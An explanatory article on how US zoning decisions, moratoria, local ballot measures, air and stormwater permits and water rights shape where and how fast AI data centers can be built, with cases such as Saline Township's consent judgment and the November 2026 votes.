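# Permits, zoning and environmental approvals as limits on AI data-center construction

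## The approvals an AI data center needs and who grants them

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Like other large industrial sites, it needs suitably zoned land, building permits, electricity, usually water for cooling, and permission for its emissions and discharges. In the United States, many separate bodies, most of them local or state, grant these permissions. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) has the heading "No single agency approves a data center", which is true across the country.

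The laws behind these approvals deal with traffic, noise, drainage, fire and smoke, and legislators wrote almost none of them with AI in mind. But because the most capable AI models depend on very large sites, these laws give county boards and state environmental agencies a say over where and how fast the leading AI developers can build, and occasionally over whether they can build at all.

### Size, cost and building time

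Researchers usually measure an AI data center by the electricity it can draw. In late November 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permit filings, covered 99 AI data centers. Together they had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power for computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to about 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest site was Colossus 2 in the Memphis area, at 1,246 megawatts. It belongs to xAI, which develops the Grok models and has been owned by SpaceX since early 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic had 1,037 megawatts, and Oracle's Abilene campus for OpenAI had 824.

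These figures are estimates and change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

The New Carlisle site had a tracked cost of $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which drew on Epoch AI's database. That is close to the typical $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The same report gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to first operation in under two years.

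### From land purchase to full operation

Project Jupiter, a data-center campus in Doña Ana County in southern New Mexico, has gone through most of the early approvals in public. The Texas developer Borderplex Digital Assets leads the project, and Oracle and OpenAI are to use the campus. The site covers 1,400 acres and would draw about 2.5 gigawatts, according to WNYC's *Worries over water*.

Zoning comes first. If the local code already allows a data center on the land, the project is by-right development, and officials must approve it if it meets written standards. Otherwise the developer needs either a rezoning or a special use permit, which many codes call a conditional use permit. In a rezoning, an elected body votes to change what owners may build on the land. A local board grants special use permits case by case after a hearing, often with conditions. Project Jupiter needed zone changes,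 and the county's planning and zoning commission approved them.

The vote that drew the crowds was on whether to authorize industrial revenue bonds for the project. County commissioners approved up to $165 billion in bonds by 4–1 in September 2025 (Raffetto, 2025, *$165B AI Data Center Project Moves Forward in New Mexico*). State legislator Micaela Lara Cadena complained to NPR that the public had known of the proposal for less than a month (Michigan Public, 2026). The bonds brought tax exemptions, so a refusal would have hurt the project's finances, but it would not have affected the project's right to build on the land. Local fights over data centers often treat the two as the same issue.

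Next the developer submits a site plan, which sets the location of buildings, roads, drainage and noise barriers. A planning board or its staff checks it against the code. The plan can also cap later growth. Saline Township, Michigan, where another campus for Oracle and OpenAI is being built, accepted industrial zoning to settle a lawsuit. The settlement requires construction to follow a site plan dated August 14, 2025 and rules out future expansion, according to The Sun Times News (2026).

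Before clearing an acre or more, the builder needs a construction stormwater permit under the federal Clean Water Act. This is normally a general permit, for which the agency sets one list of conditions in advance and each builder joins by filing a notice of intent and a plan for controlling runoff. Project Jupiter's contractors filed theirs with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the program itself in New Mexico, and proposed to disturb 600 acres. El Chuqueño's *The Santa Teresa Data Center* reported that they filed on September 18, 2025, one day before the county's bond vote. The builder then needs building permits, for which local building and fire officials check structures, fuel storage, batteries and fire suppression against the code. These officials have no general power to refuse a compliant design because the neighbors dislike it.

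A data center's water can come from a city utility or from the developer's own wells. When a city utility supplies it, the state's water-rights office often isn't involved. Project Jupiter bought existing water rights from a sod farm and plans to use non-potable groundwater, according to the Daily Lobo (2026). A water shortage doesn't physically prevent a developer from building the shell, but a site that relies on water for cooling can't run without enough of it.

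An air permit covers the engines and turbines on the site. Project Jupiter needs a large one because it would generate its own electricity. In March 2026 Oracle wrote to the New Mexico Environment Department in support of permits for two gas-fired plants (Oracle, 2026). The next month Oracle and Borderplex replaced the turbines with fuel cells in their plans, partly because of local opposition, so the department had a revised application to consider. In July Oracle was still urging approval of that application.

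A developer that is refused an air permit cannot install the power equipment but can still build the computer halls. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that construction continued on Vantage Data Centers' $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin, while the permits for 45 diesel backup generators were still in draft. Regulators sometimes allow equipment to be installed before final approval, too. Planet Detroit (2026) found that Michigan's environmental agency issued a waiver that let the developer in Saline Township install generators three months before the agency granted the final permits.

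The final steps are inspections and a certificate of occupancy, without which nobody may lawfully use the building. Large emitters also need an operating permit, which sets the conditions for keeping their equipment running. Project Jupiter is still some way from receiving either the certificate or the operating permit.

| Approval | Who usually decides | Discretion | What a refusal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
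| Rezoning or special use permit | City or county elected body; for some special uses, an appointed board | Wide for rezoning; narrower for special uses | All construction on that land, or only expansion if the site already operates |
| Site plan | Planning board or local staff | Narrow if the plan meets the code | Construction, and later additions |
| Construction stormwater permit | State water agency; EPA in a few states | Very narrow | Clearing and grading |
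| Building permit | Local building and fire officials | Narrow | Construction of the building concerned |
| Water supply | Local utility, or a state agency for new water rights | Varies by state and source | Mainly operation |
| Air construction permit | State or local air agency | Technical judgment under legal standards | Building turbines or generators |
| Certificate of occupancy | Local building official | Narrow | Use of the finished building |
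| Air operating permit | State or local air agency | Technical judgment under legal standards | Continued running of the equipment |

The steps that give officials the most discretion tend to take the longest. Rodgers Consulting's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a flow chart for Maryland, allows 12 to 24 months for a rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan, 6 to 9 for a site plan and another 6 to 9 for detailed engineering plans. The grading permit takes 2 to 3 months and the building permit 1 to 2. Done in sequence, these steps take 39 to 65 months. A developer who starts with correctly zoned land saves at least a year, and state permitting can proceed during the local reviews.

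By-right land therefore carries a premium, though the law firm Reed Smith points out that limits on height, water towers or noise can still rule out a data center where the use itself is lawful. Local officials cannot attach their own conditions to a by-right approval. AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* recommends that local governments require case-by-case approval for every data center and expansion, and cites Chandler, Arizona, as a city that bars data centers unless it has explicitly approved them.

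### Where the powers come from

American states have a general power to regulate land, health and safety. They delegate much of their power over land use to cities and counties by statute, and can take it back the same way. California's cities and counties, for instance, approve rezonings, site plans and use permits under the state's Planning and Zoning Law. Utah makes an exception inside the project areas of its Military Installation Development Authority, where that state body makes the land-use decisions instead of the city or county.

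Ungovr's *United States* notes that no federal statute licenses data centers as such. Federal law applies to particular effects of a project, chiefly air pollution, water pollution and damage to wetlands. It also applies to projects that need a federal decision. Even where federal law applies, state agencies do most of the administration. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits for common pollutants, and each state writes an implementation plan that contains its permit rules. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI relies on this power to seek enforcement of Mississippi's permit rules in federal court.

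The bodies that can consider whether a data center belongs in a place are separate from those that examine what it will emit. Michigan's environmental agency, EGLE, states in *Data centers and environmental review* that it "does not determine data center locations". Its Indiana counterpart, IDEM, also says it has no authority over local zoning. Such agencies test an application against legal standards, and if it meets them, public hostility gives the agency little ground for refusal.

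Port Washington residents urged the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources at a hearing to deny the generator permits, but the department had already found that the generators would meet air pollution limits. The air permit was one of the department's few chances to weigh in on the project, according to News From The States. Its other decisions had been quick. The department's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal* records that Vantage first applied for stormwater coverage on August 22, 2025 and had coverage for the main project areas by December 11. The Sierra Club (2026) sued because the department had issued permits without a full environmental impact statement. The October 2026 settlement commits the department to a statewide review of data center development.

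### Withholding, withdrawing and enforcing

A public body can use an approval against a project in three ways, and the legal position differs considerably between them. The first is withholding, which means refusing an approval that the developer does not yet have. A moratorium withholds approvals from a whole class of projects at once by temporarily halting the acceptance or granting of applications. Delay helps the public body in these cases because the developer cannot lawfully proceed until it gets an answer.

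By the time a government withdraws an approval, the developer has spent money in reliance on it and may have legal protection against losing it. The AI Now Institute argues that city rules should include the power to revoke a permit or a certificate of occupancy, because small fines will not discipline companies of this size.

Enforcing an approval means acting against someone who builds or operates without it. The burden then shifts to an agency or a private plaintiff. While the equipment runs, they have to notice the breach, show that the law required a permit, and persuade a court or an official to order a stop.

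### Why data centers build their own power plants

Until recently an AI data center's air permit was a minor matter, since a site on the public grid needs only backup generators. Long waits for grid connections changed this. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 study by the research firm Cleanview, reports that a new data center in northern Virginia can wait as long as seven years. In Ohio, the utility AEP stopped signing new data center agreements in March 2023 and resumed only in July 2025. In Texas, large customers' requests for grid connections grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 gigawatts in November 2025.

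Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10–12 million per megawatt each year, so a one-gigawatt site that opens three years late forgoes $30 billion or more in revenue. With that much revenue at stake, developers will accept inefficient generators if they can get them soon. In some cases, the most efficient gas turbines won't be delivered until the early 2030s, while GE Vernova advertises that it can install a trailer-mounted 35-megawatt turbine in 14 days.

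Cleanview found 59 American data centers whose developers plan about 90 gigawatts of their own generation. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 on-site gas plants with over 115 gigawatts of capacity, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). Most of this capacity is only planned. About 2 gigawatts were running in mid-2026, of which 1,498 megawatts belonged to xAI.

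A developer that generates its own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection must wait for an air permit instead. This permit can be a minor issue at a grid-connected site, but an off-grid data center can't operate without it. The main generators of a gigawatt campus can emit enough to need the stricter federal permit for major sources. In Vineland, New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant. It has promised Microsoft computing capacity there in nine stages, seven of which depend on the plant.

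Many developers had xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, in mind as an example. In September 2024, when the site held 100,000 Nvidia chips, Elon Musk wrote, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company to expect 24 months, and it then doubled the site in another 92 days. The 122 days are the company's own count, but Cleanview's reconstruction also puts the time from site work to power at roughly four months.

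Two shortcuts made the pace possible. The company moved into a closed Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, so it did not have to build a new shell. It also brought in gas generators on trailers instead of waiting for the utility, and ran turbines without air permits, which started the dispute in Memphis. Comparable clusters elsewhere took around 15 months. Few permit procedures are fast enough for either schedule. In Utah, the air monitoring that some projects must complete before construction adds about a year, three times as long as xAI says it took to build Colossus 1.

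## Zoning votes, moratoria and ballot measures

A city or county that doesn't want a data center can deny the project's rezoning or special use permit, or remove data centers from the uses its zoning code allows by right. It can also halt applications with a moratorium, ban data centers outright, or put the matter to its voters. These measures work best against a developer that has not yet gained a legal right to build, and most do not affect projects already under construction.

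### Refusing one project

A rezoning application normally goes first to a planning commission, which holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. The elected body then votes. Courts treat that vote as lawmaking and rarely overturn a refusal if the body had a plausible reason for it. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center. Its treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the emergency services weren't ready for it (Planet Detroit, 2025).

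Officials have less freedom with a special use permit. The zoning code already allows the use in principle, so the board must judge the application against the code's criteria, such as noise, traffic and fit with neighboring land. The board needs evidence from the hearing to support a refusal, and a court can reverse a refusal based only on how many people objected.

Local governments also reject projects at the site-plan stage. In June 2026 the planning commission of Allen Park, Michigan, denied the site plan for a 26-megawatt data center after postponing the vote three times (Cunningham, 2026, *Data center site plan denied in Allen Park after voting was postponed*). A refusal this late is harder to defend if the plan meets the code's written standards, and the developer can often fix the plan's faults and resubmit it.

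Rejecting one application doesn't change the zoning code, so the same developer can usually apply again, and another can propose a nearby site. Localities that expect more proposals therefore tend to change the code.

### Changing the rules for every project

The mildest change is to end by-right approval. In September 2026, the planning commission of Prince William County, Virginia, recommended this for data centers, according to Strisker's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026), a trade newsletter on local regulation. If the county's elected supervisors adopt the recommendation, developers on the affected land will need case-by-case approval. The same month, the council of North Little Rock, Arkansas, restricted data center campuses to one class of industrial land, where a developer needs a conditional use permit and must prove that the project won't strain the electricity and water systems.

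In September, the fiscal court (governing body) of Woodford County, Kentucky, voted unanimously for a permanent ban on all data centers, the first by any county in the state. Strisker cites the public radio station WUKY for the vote. The same decision restricted landfills and large battery storage. The ban has no expiry date, but a later fiscal court could repeal it by an ordinary vote.

### How a moratorium works

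Writing new zoning rules takes months, and in some states a developer who files a complete application in the meantime can insist on the old rules. A moratorium prevents this by stopping applications first. The village council of McDonald, Ohio, passed a one-year emergency moratorium 5–0 one day after the developer Oppidan presented plans for eight to 12 data center buildings on a former steel mill site.

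Most localities must publish notice of a proposed moratorium and hold a public hearing before they vote, although emergency procedures can shorten this. In North Carolina the ordinance must also state the problem, explain why other measures would not solve it, set an end date and give a schedule for the work in the meantime. Durham County, North Carolina, held its hearing on August 24, 2026. *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers* (Platt 2026) reports that the commissioners voted 4–1 that evening to stop accepting and processing applications for data centers larger than 100,000 square feet. ("Hyperscale" means warehouse-sized in the industry.) Many of the residents who spoke had asked for a moratorium without exceptions. According to *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (Michaels and Chen 2026), the halt lasts nine months, which brings the county into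 line with the city of Durham's own pause until May 2027. Because the two halts end at the same time, a developer can't avoid one by applying on the other side of the city limits.

The length of moratoria varies widely. Palm Beach County, Florida, voted unanimously on September 24 to give itself one year to research and draft rules for large AI data centers (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). Pima County, Arizona, chose 120 days on a narrow vote, and Lima, Ohio, chose 18 months. State law sometimes determines the length. A town in Maine can impose a moratorium for at most 180 days before it has to justify a renewal. The usual limit in Oregon is 120 days, which the city of Woodburn adopted. California cities can start with a 45-day urgency ordinance if four-fifths of the council agree, and San Francisco was considering one in September.

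Nearly every moratorium has exemptions. Some depend on size, as in Durham County, or on the type of facility. The moratorium in Marysville, Kansas, covered hyperscale, cloud, AI and cryptocurrency sites but not ordinary server rooms. The most important exemptions are for projects already under way. Lima's 18-month halt does not apply to a Google data center under construction there, and the 180-day halt in Statesville, North Carolina, does not cover a Compass project that has begun. Woodburn and Foley, Alabama, had no pending applications when they adopted their moratoria. A long list of moratoria can therefore overstate how much construction they have stopped.

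When a moratorium ends, the locality can adopt new rules, let the old code apply again or extend the halt. Baltimore County, Maryland, extended its moratorium by a year on September 22, according to Bansil (2026), in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*. Bulloch County, Georgia, has extended its moratorium more than once because the commissioners could not agree on what should follow. On September 1, when the moratorium already ran to December 31, 2026, they voted 4–3 against a zoning amendment to exclude data centers permanently, with the chairman breaking the tie, as the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair's tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026) reported. They kept the moratorium and decided to name a working group of 21 citizens to study data centers. On December 1 a bare quorum voted 3–0 to extend the moratorium for another six months, according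 to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). As a result, nobody can get a permit for a data center in the unincorporated county until about the middle of 2027.

Some boards have rejected moratoria. The town board of Massena, New York, voted one down in September, which cleared the way for a 400-megawatt project.

### Putting the question to voters

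Residents can force a vote by petition in two ways. A referendum challenges something the council has already passed, such as a rezoning, and an initiative proposes a new law. Councils can also refer a question to the ballot, but *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that citizen petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 data center measures scheduled as of September 2026. Opponents can often take a rezoning to a referendum because it counts as lawmaking, but they usually can't challenge a special use permit this way because it counts as applying existing law.

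Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezonings and filed 1,529 in March 2026, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters rejected all four rezonings in November.

Many petitions fail before anyone votes. The town clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures against a 600-acre campus because the sheets lacked legal descriptions of the properties. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. A petition can also have an unintended result. Residents of Mason, Michigan, sought a referendum on an ordinance regulating data centers that they thought was too weak. The city council repealed the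 ordinance 4–2 instead of sending it to the ballot. Mayor Russell Whipple said a pending vote would have suspended the ordinance for five months and prevented the council from replacing it.

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local data-center measures on November 3, 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of them were in Ohio. Voters favored restriction in 40 of the 41. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's breakdown, which the following table rearranges by legal effect.

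| Measure | Number | Result | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed | Binding |
| Partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 | Passed | Binding |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed | Binding |
| First zoning rules for unincorporated land | 2 | Passed | Binding |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Passed | Binding |
| Financial guarantees from developers who seek certain tax incentives | 1 | Passed | Binding |
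| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Passed | None |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Failed | None |
| Rezoning of particular parcels | 4 | Failed | Land stays residential |
| Data centers as an approved use of one area | 1 | Failed | Use stays unapproved |
| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Failed | Terms do not stand |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Failed | No new review |

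Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so officials can ignore the results. Twenty-five created new binding restrictions, and 17 of those were bans of some kind. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) overstates the results when it reports that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, either banned data centers or halted all planned ones.

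Several Ohio bans, including those in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, apply only above 25 megawatts. They allow small facilities but block any site on the scale of the leading AI developers' campuses, which draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio while Bonatesta counts three, probably because Ballotpedia classifies a ban with even narrow exceptions as partial.

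Some of these bans will be hard to undo. Edgewater, Florida, wrote its ban into the city charter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*), and a later council can't repeal a charter provision by an ordinary vote. The campaign group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Grove City, Ohio, instead now requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or uses over half a million gallons of water daily, according to Bonatesta. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar rule from another Ohio city in *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), finding that a referendum on land-use changes did not in itself deny a developer due process.

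Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's plan to build a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts there.

Harwood's vote was weaker evidence of support for data centers than the headlines suggested. Voters rejected, 325–105, a proposal to require an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a large project of any kind. According to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026), the measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar Applied Digital site for which the council had rezoned 320 acres in September 2025. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because its requirements would have been a financial burden on such a small city.

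By mid-November, voters had decided 47 data center measures in 2026 and favored limits in 46, according to McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Four more were due in December. Two, in Clarksville, Arkansas, concerned bonds of up to $55 billion in total for a data center and did not directly decide whether it would go ahead. The others were a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, and a ban on sites of 25 megawatts or more in Mandan, North Dakota. No state held a statewide vote. Supporters of a proposed Ohio constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts failed to gather the required 413,487 signatures by July.

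### Legal limits on refusal

Local land-use powers come from the state, and states differ on moratoria. New Jersey prohibits most of them unless there is a clear and imminent danger to public health. Virginia's supreme court ruled in 1975 that Fairfax County had no authority to suspend the filing of site plans, so changing which uses are allowed by right is legally safer for Virginia counties than a moratorium. Legal doubts can also stop a moratorium in a state that permits them. Commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected one on legal advice, although Durham County went ahead with one under the same state law.

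The US Constitution also limits moratoria, because a government that takes private property must pay for it. Landowners have argued that a building halt takes their land for as long as it lasts. The Supreme Court considered this argument in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. The Court held by 6–3 that a temporary halt does not automatically require compensation, even if it prevents all development while it lasts. Judges must instead weigh the owner's economic loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, and Baltimore County's has now lasted longer than that. But an owner who can't build a data center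 can usually still farm the land or build something else, so a claim for compensation would be hard to win.

Developers have had more success with the doctrine of exclusionary zoning. It began as protection for people whom zoning kept out of wealthy areas, and in many states it still mainly concerns housing, but a few states also apply it to businesses. Pennsylvania's courts expect a municipality to make room somewhere for every lawful use. Michigan's zoning law bars a locality from totally excluding a lawful land use if there is a demonstrated need for it in the locality or the surrounding area, unless the locality has no suitable place for it. In these states, a town therefore takes a much greater legal risk by banning data centers outright than by refusing one site while permitting them on another.

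### The Saline Township lawsuit

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor. The developer Related Digital asked the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland for the campus that Oracle and OpenAI are to use. The township board voted 4–1 against the rezoning on September 10, 2025. Two days later, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued in county court, alleging exclusionary zoning.

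The township's zoning code had an industrial category, I-1, that would have allowed a data center. But the township had not zoned any land I-1, and its future land use map did not identify any for it. The developer's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing," according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. David Landry, an attorney for the township, told residents that the plaintiffs had evidence that the use was lawful and needed. He said a court might assess the need across all of Washtenaw County, The Sun Times News reported. That would have made the need easier to prove, because the township couldn't have argued that its own residents had no use for a data center.

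The plaintiffs' lawyer also warned that they might add a claim for money damages. Fred Lucas, another attorney for the township, mentioned a northern Michigan township that had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, and called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible" (Planet Detroit, 2025). At the start of October, after more than two hours in closed session, the board voted 4–1 to settle, with the supervisor, James Marion, voting no. Lucas told WEMU, in *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025), that the vote did not mean the board supported the project.

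The parties settled through a consent judgment, a court order on terms both sides accept, and filed it on October 15, five weeks after the refusal. It limits the data center to 250 acres and 55 decibels of noise, and it forbids the use of water for cooling. Related Digital agreed to pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects. The version the board approved also barred a power plant on the property and required the developer to restore the land if the data center stood unused for five years, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*.

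Lucas argued that the township would have received none of these protections if it had lost in court. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have asked for far more or refused to settle. The project's estimated cost has since risen to more than $43 billion (Braddock, 2026, *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*), and the $14 million in one-time payments is about 0.03% of that.

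Kathryn Haushalter, who owns land nearby, then moved to intervene in the case. She argued that the board had broken Michigan's Open Meetings Act by not voting on the settlement in public, and her lawyer argued that the consent judgment amounted to a kind of conditional zoning that the township's own ordinance prohibits. A judge denied the motion, according to Planet Detroit. In January 2026 a township zoning vote blocked a referendum on the project (ClickOnDetroit, 2026). The board has since voted 5–0 to return the site to agricultural zoning, but the consent judgment still allows the developer to build. Landry emphasized that the rezoning would not stop construction, The Sun Times News reported.

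The dispute has moved to taxes. In July 2026 the Saline Township board unanimously approved a tax abatement for Oracle, capped at the project's original cost of $4.8 billion (Lee, 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*). A resident and her attorney have asked the state tax commission to intervene, arguing that the township skipped required steps (Michigan Advance, 2026, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break*).

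No court decided whether the refusal was unlawful. Marion had been willing to let a court decide, but for a small township the risk of damages was enough to end the case. Lucas said that Saline Township was vulnerable because it had no industrial land, so other communities may have more room to resist. He also thought that having one industrial site would help protect the township from similar lawsuits in the future.

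### The arguments for and against refusal

A Gallup survey found that about 71% of American adults oppose a data center in their area, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. In a November NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose one in their community.

Opponents' reasons depend partly on the place. At the Durham County hearing, farmer Emily Sutton said, "I need water to grow food," and objected to competing with data centers for land. In Bulloch County, Commissioner Nick Newkirk used a loudspeaker on the dais to let colleagues hear a noise level similar to what he had recorded near xAI's Colossus 2. He measured 60 decibels from the back of the room. Electricity prices come up almost everywhere. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door. Davis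 also objects that companies choose Black and other marginalized communities for their sites, a complaint that Black-led groups in Memphis had already made about xAI.

Many residents also object to how officials made the decision. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the Harwood measure, said the speed of the Applied Digital project had "blindsided" residents. Tim Cywinski of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter said rural governments often lack the staff to analyze a large project's long-term effects. This lack of staff is the best argument for a moratorium, which gives a small planning office time to hire experts and write standards before it faces a developer with far greater resources. The argument weakens with each extension if the locality is no closer to having rules.

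Developers and the officials who support them point first to tax revenue. Related Digital said its project would bring Saline Township at least $1.6 million a year through 2039, about $700 for each resident, and local schools $8 million a year. The amount a locality collects depends on the tax breaks it grants, which is why Perry, Ohio, voted to require financial guarantees from developers who seek tax breaks. Building-trades unions often support data centers for the construction work. According to California Insider, Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, has thanked the companies involved for "betting on Michigan" and linked such projects to the state's efforts to attract new industries.

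Some officials accept that data centers will cause some harm but argue that elected bodies are entitled to allow it in return for economic benefits. Lawyers defending an Illinois county's approval of a data center in court said the county can "value economic development more than the potential for a little bit of pollution" (Raju, 2026, *Judge weighs data center lawsuit's future*). The same reasoning supports a county that refuses a data center because it gives more weight to the pollution.

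The wider objection to local refusal is that it harms people outside the locality. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, expects that a faster spread of moratoria would slow future data-center development. A single town has little reason to consider this, since it would get the noise and traffic while most users of the AI services live elsewhere. But a town that accepts a data center for the nation's benefit has no assurance that the nation will compensate it, and its bargaining power depends on being able to refuse.

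Sarah Mills, who directs a University of Michigan center that helps communities plan for energy projects, advises them to decide what land uses they can handle before a developer arrives. In Michigan, a township that has already set aside suitable land for data centers also faces much less risk of an exclusionary-zoning suit if it refuses one elsewhere.

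## Water rights and water permits

A city with no zoning power over a data center may still control its water. Tucson, Arizona, used this power in August 2025, when it refused to annex the site of a large campus called Project Blue and thereby denied it city water. The developer redesigned the cooling system, obtained rights to pump groundwater and began building anyway. The effect of refusing water depends on how the site is cooled and which water approval the public body controls.

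### The right to take water and the agreement to supply it

States decide who may take water from a river or an aquifer (an underground layer that holds water). Most western states follow the rule of prior appropriation, under which the earliest user has the first claim in a shortage. These rights are a kind of property, and owners can often sell them separately from the land. Where existing users already claim all the water, a developer has to buy an existing right, as Project Jupiter did from a sod farm in New Mexico. The state then checks that the right is valid and that the new use won't harm other users.

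Water law in eastern states began with the riparian rule, which gives everyone who owns land along a river a reasonable use of its water. Many of these states now require permits for large withdrawals, and the permitting agency can consider the effects on neighbors and on the river. An eastern agency may have more grounds to refuse a withdrawal than a western one, but water is usually less scarce in the East. In the West, the main obstacle is often the price of an existing water right, which is small compared with the cost of an AI campus. Groundwater often has separate rules in both regions.

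A developer without a water right can't use its own wells or river intake, but it can buy water from someone who already has rights, usually a utility, which is often a city department. Utilities generally have to serve customers within their service area on similar terms, and have much more freedom to refuse those outside it. Until August 2025, a company with zoning approval inside Tucson could draw almost unlimited water. The city council then adopted an ordinance that requires large users to apply for service and show how they will conserve water, according to AZ Luminaria (2025).

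Memphis's utility draws drinking water from the Memphis Sand aquifer and also supplies xAI's Colossus 1. xAI has planned a plant to clean wastewater for cooling, which would reduce demand on the aquifer. The company would still need the city's cooperation, because the wastewater comes from the city's sewers.

Some governments require large users to report their water use. Strisker reported in September 2026 that Texas governor Greg Abbott had ordered penalties for data centers that evade mandatory reporting. Such penalties help officials plan but don't limit how much water a site uses.

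### Discharge, runoff and wetlands

Data centers that use cooling towers need separate permission to take water and to release it. As water evaporates in a tower, it leaves minerals and treatment chemicals behind, so operators must regularly drain some of the concentrated water. To release it into a river, they need a Clean Water Act discharge permit, which the state environmental agency issues in most states. To send it into a public sewer, they need the sewer utility's consent. If both the agency and the utility refuse, the developer can still construct the building but can't run a cooling system that has to drain.

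Before clearing land, a builder needs a construction stormwater permit, which covers the mud and debris that rain washes off the site. The builder also needs a permit, usually from the US Army Corps of Engineers, to fill a wetland or stream that federal law protects. A refusal blocks construction only on the protected part of the site, so developers often move their buildings to another part. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court reduced the number of wetlands that federal law protects, so fewer projects need a permit to fill them.

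SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has had trouble with the distinction between wastewater and stormwater at its Texas rocket launch site. The state's environmental agency, TCEQ, reviewed the records in July 2024 and found that the site had permit coverage for construction stormwater, but its application for an industrial wastewater permit was still pending. SpaceX settled a federal penalty case under the Clean Water Act in EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2024).

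### How the cooling system changes the need for water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to move outdoors. Evaporative cooling evaporates water to do this, which takes little electricity but consumes the water. In a closed loop, liquid circulates through sealed pipes and picks up heat from the computers, and operators rarely need to replace the liquid.

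"Closed-loop" cooling describes only the indoor part of the system, so it does not guarantee low water use, although developers often present it that way. Outdoors, the loop can release its heat through an evaporative tower, which consumes a lot of water, or through radiators and fans, which need very little. On hot days the air may be too warm for radiators and fans alone, and the site then has to run compressors like those in an air conditioner. These use the most electricity when households are also running their air conditioners.

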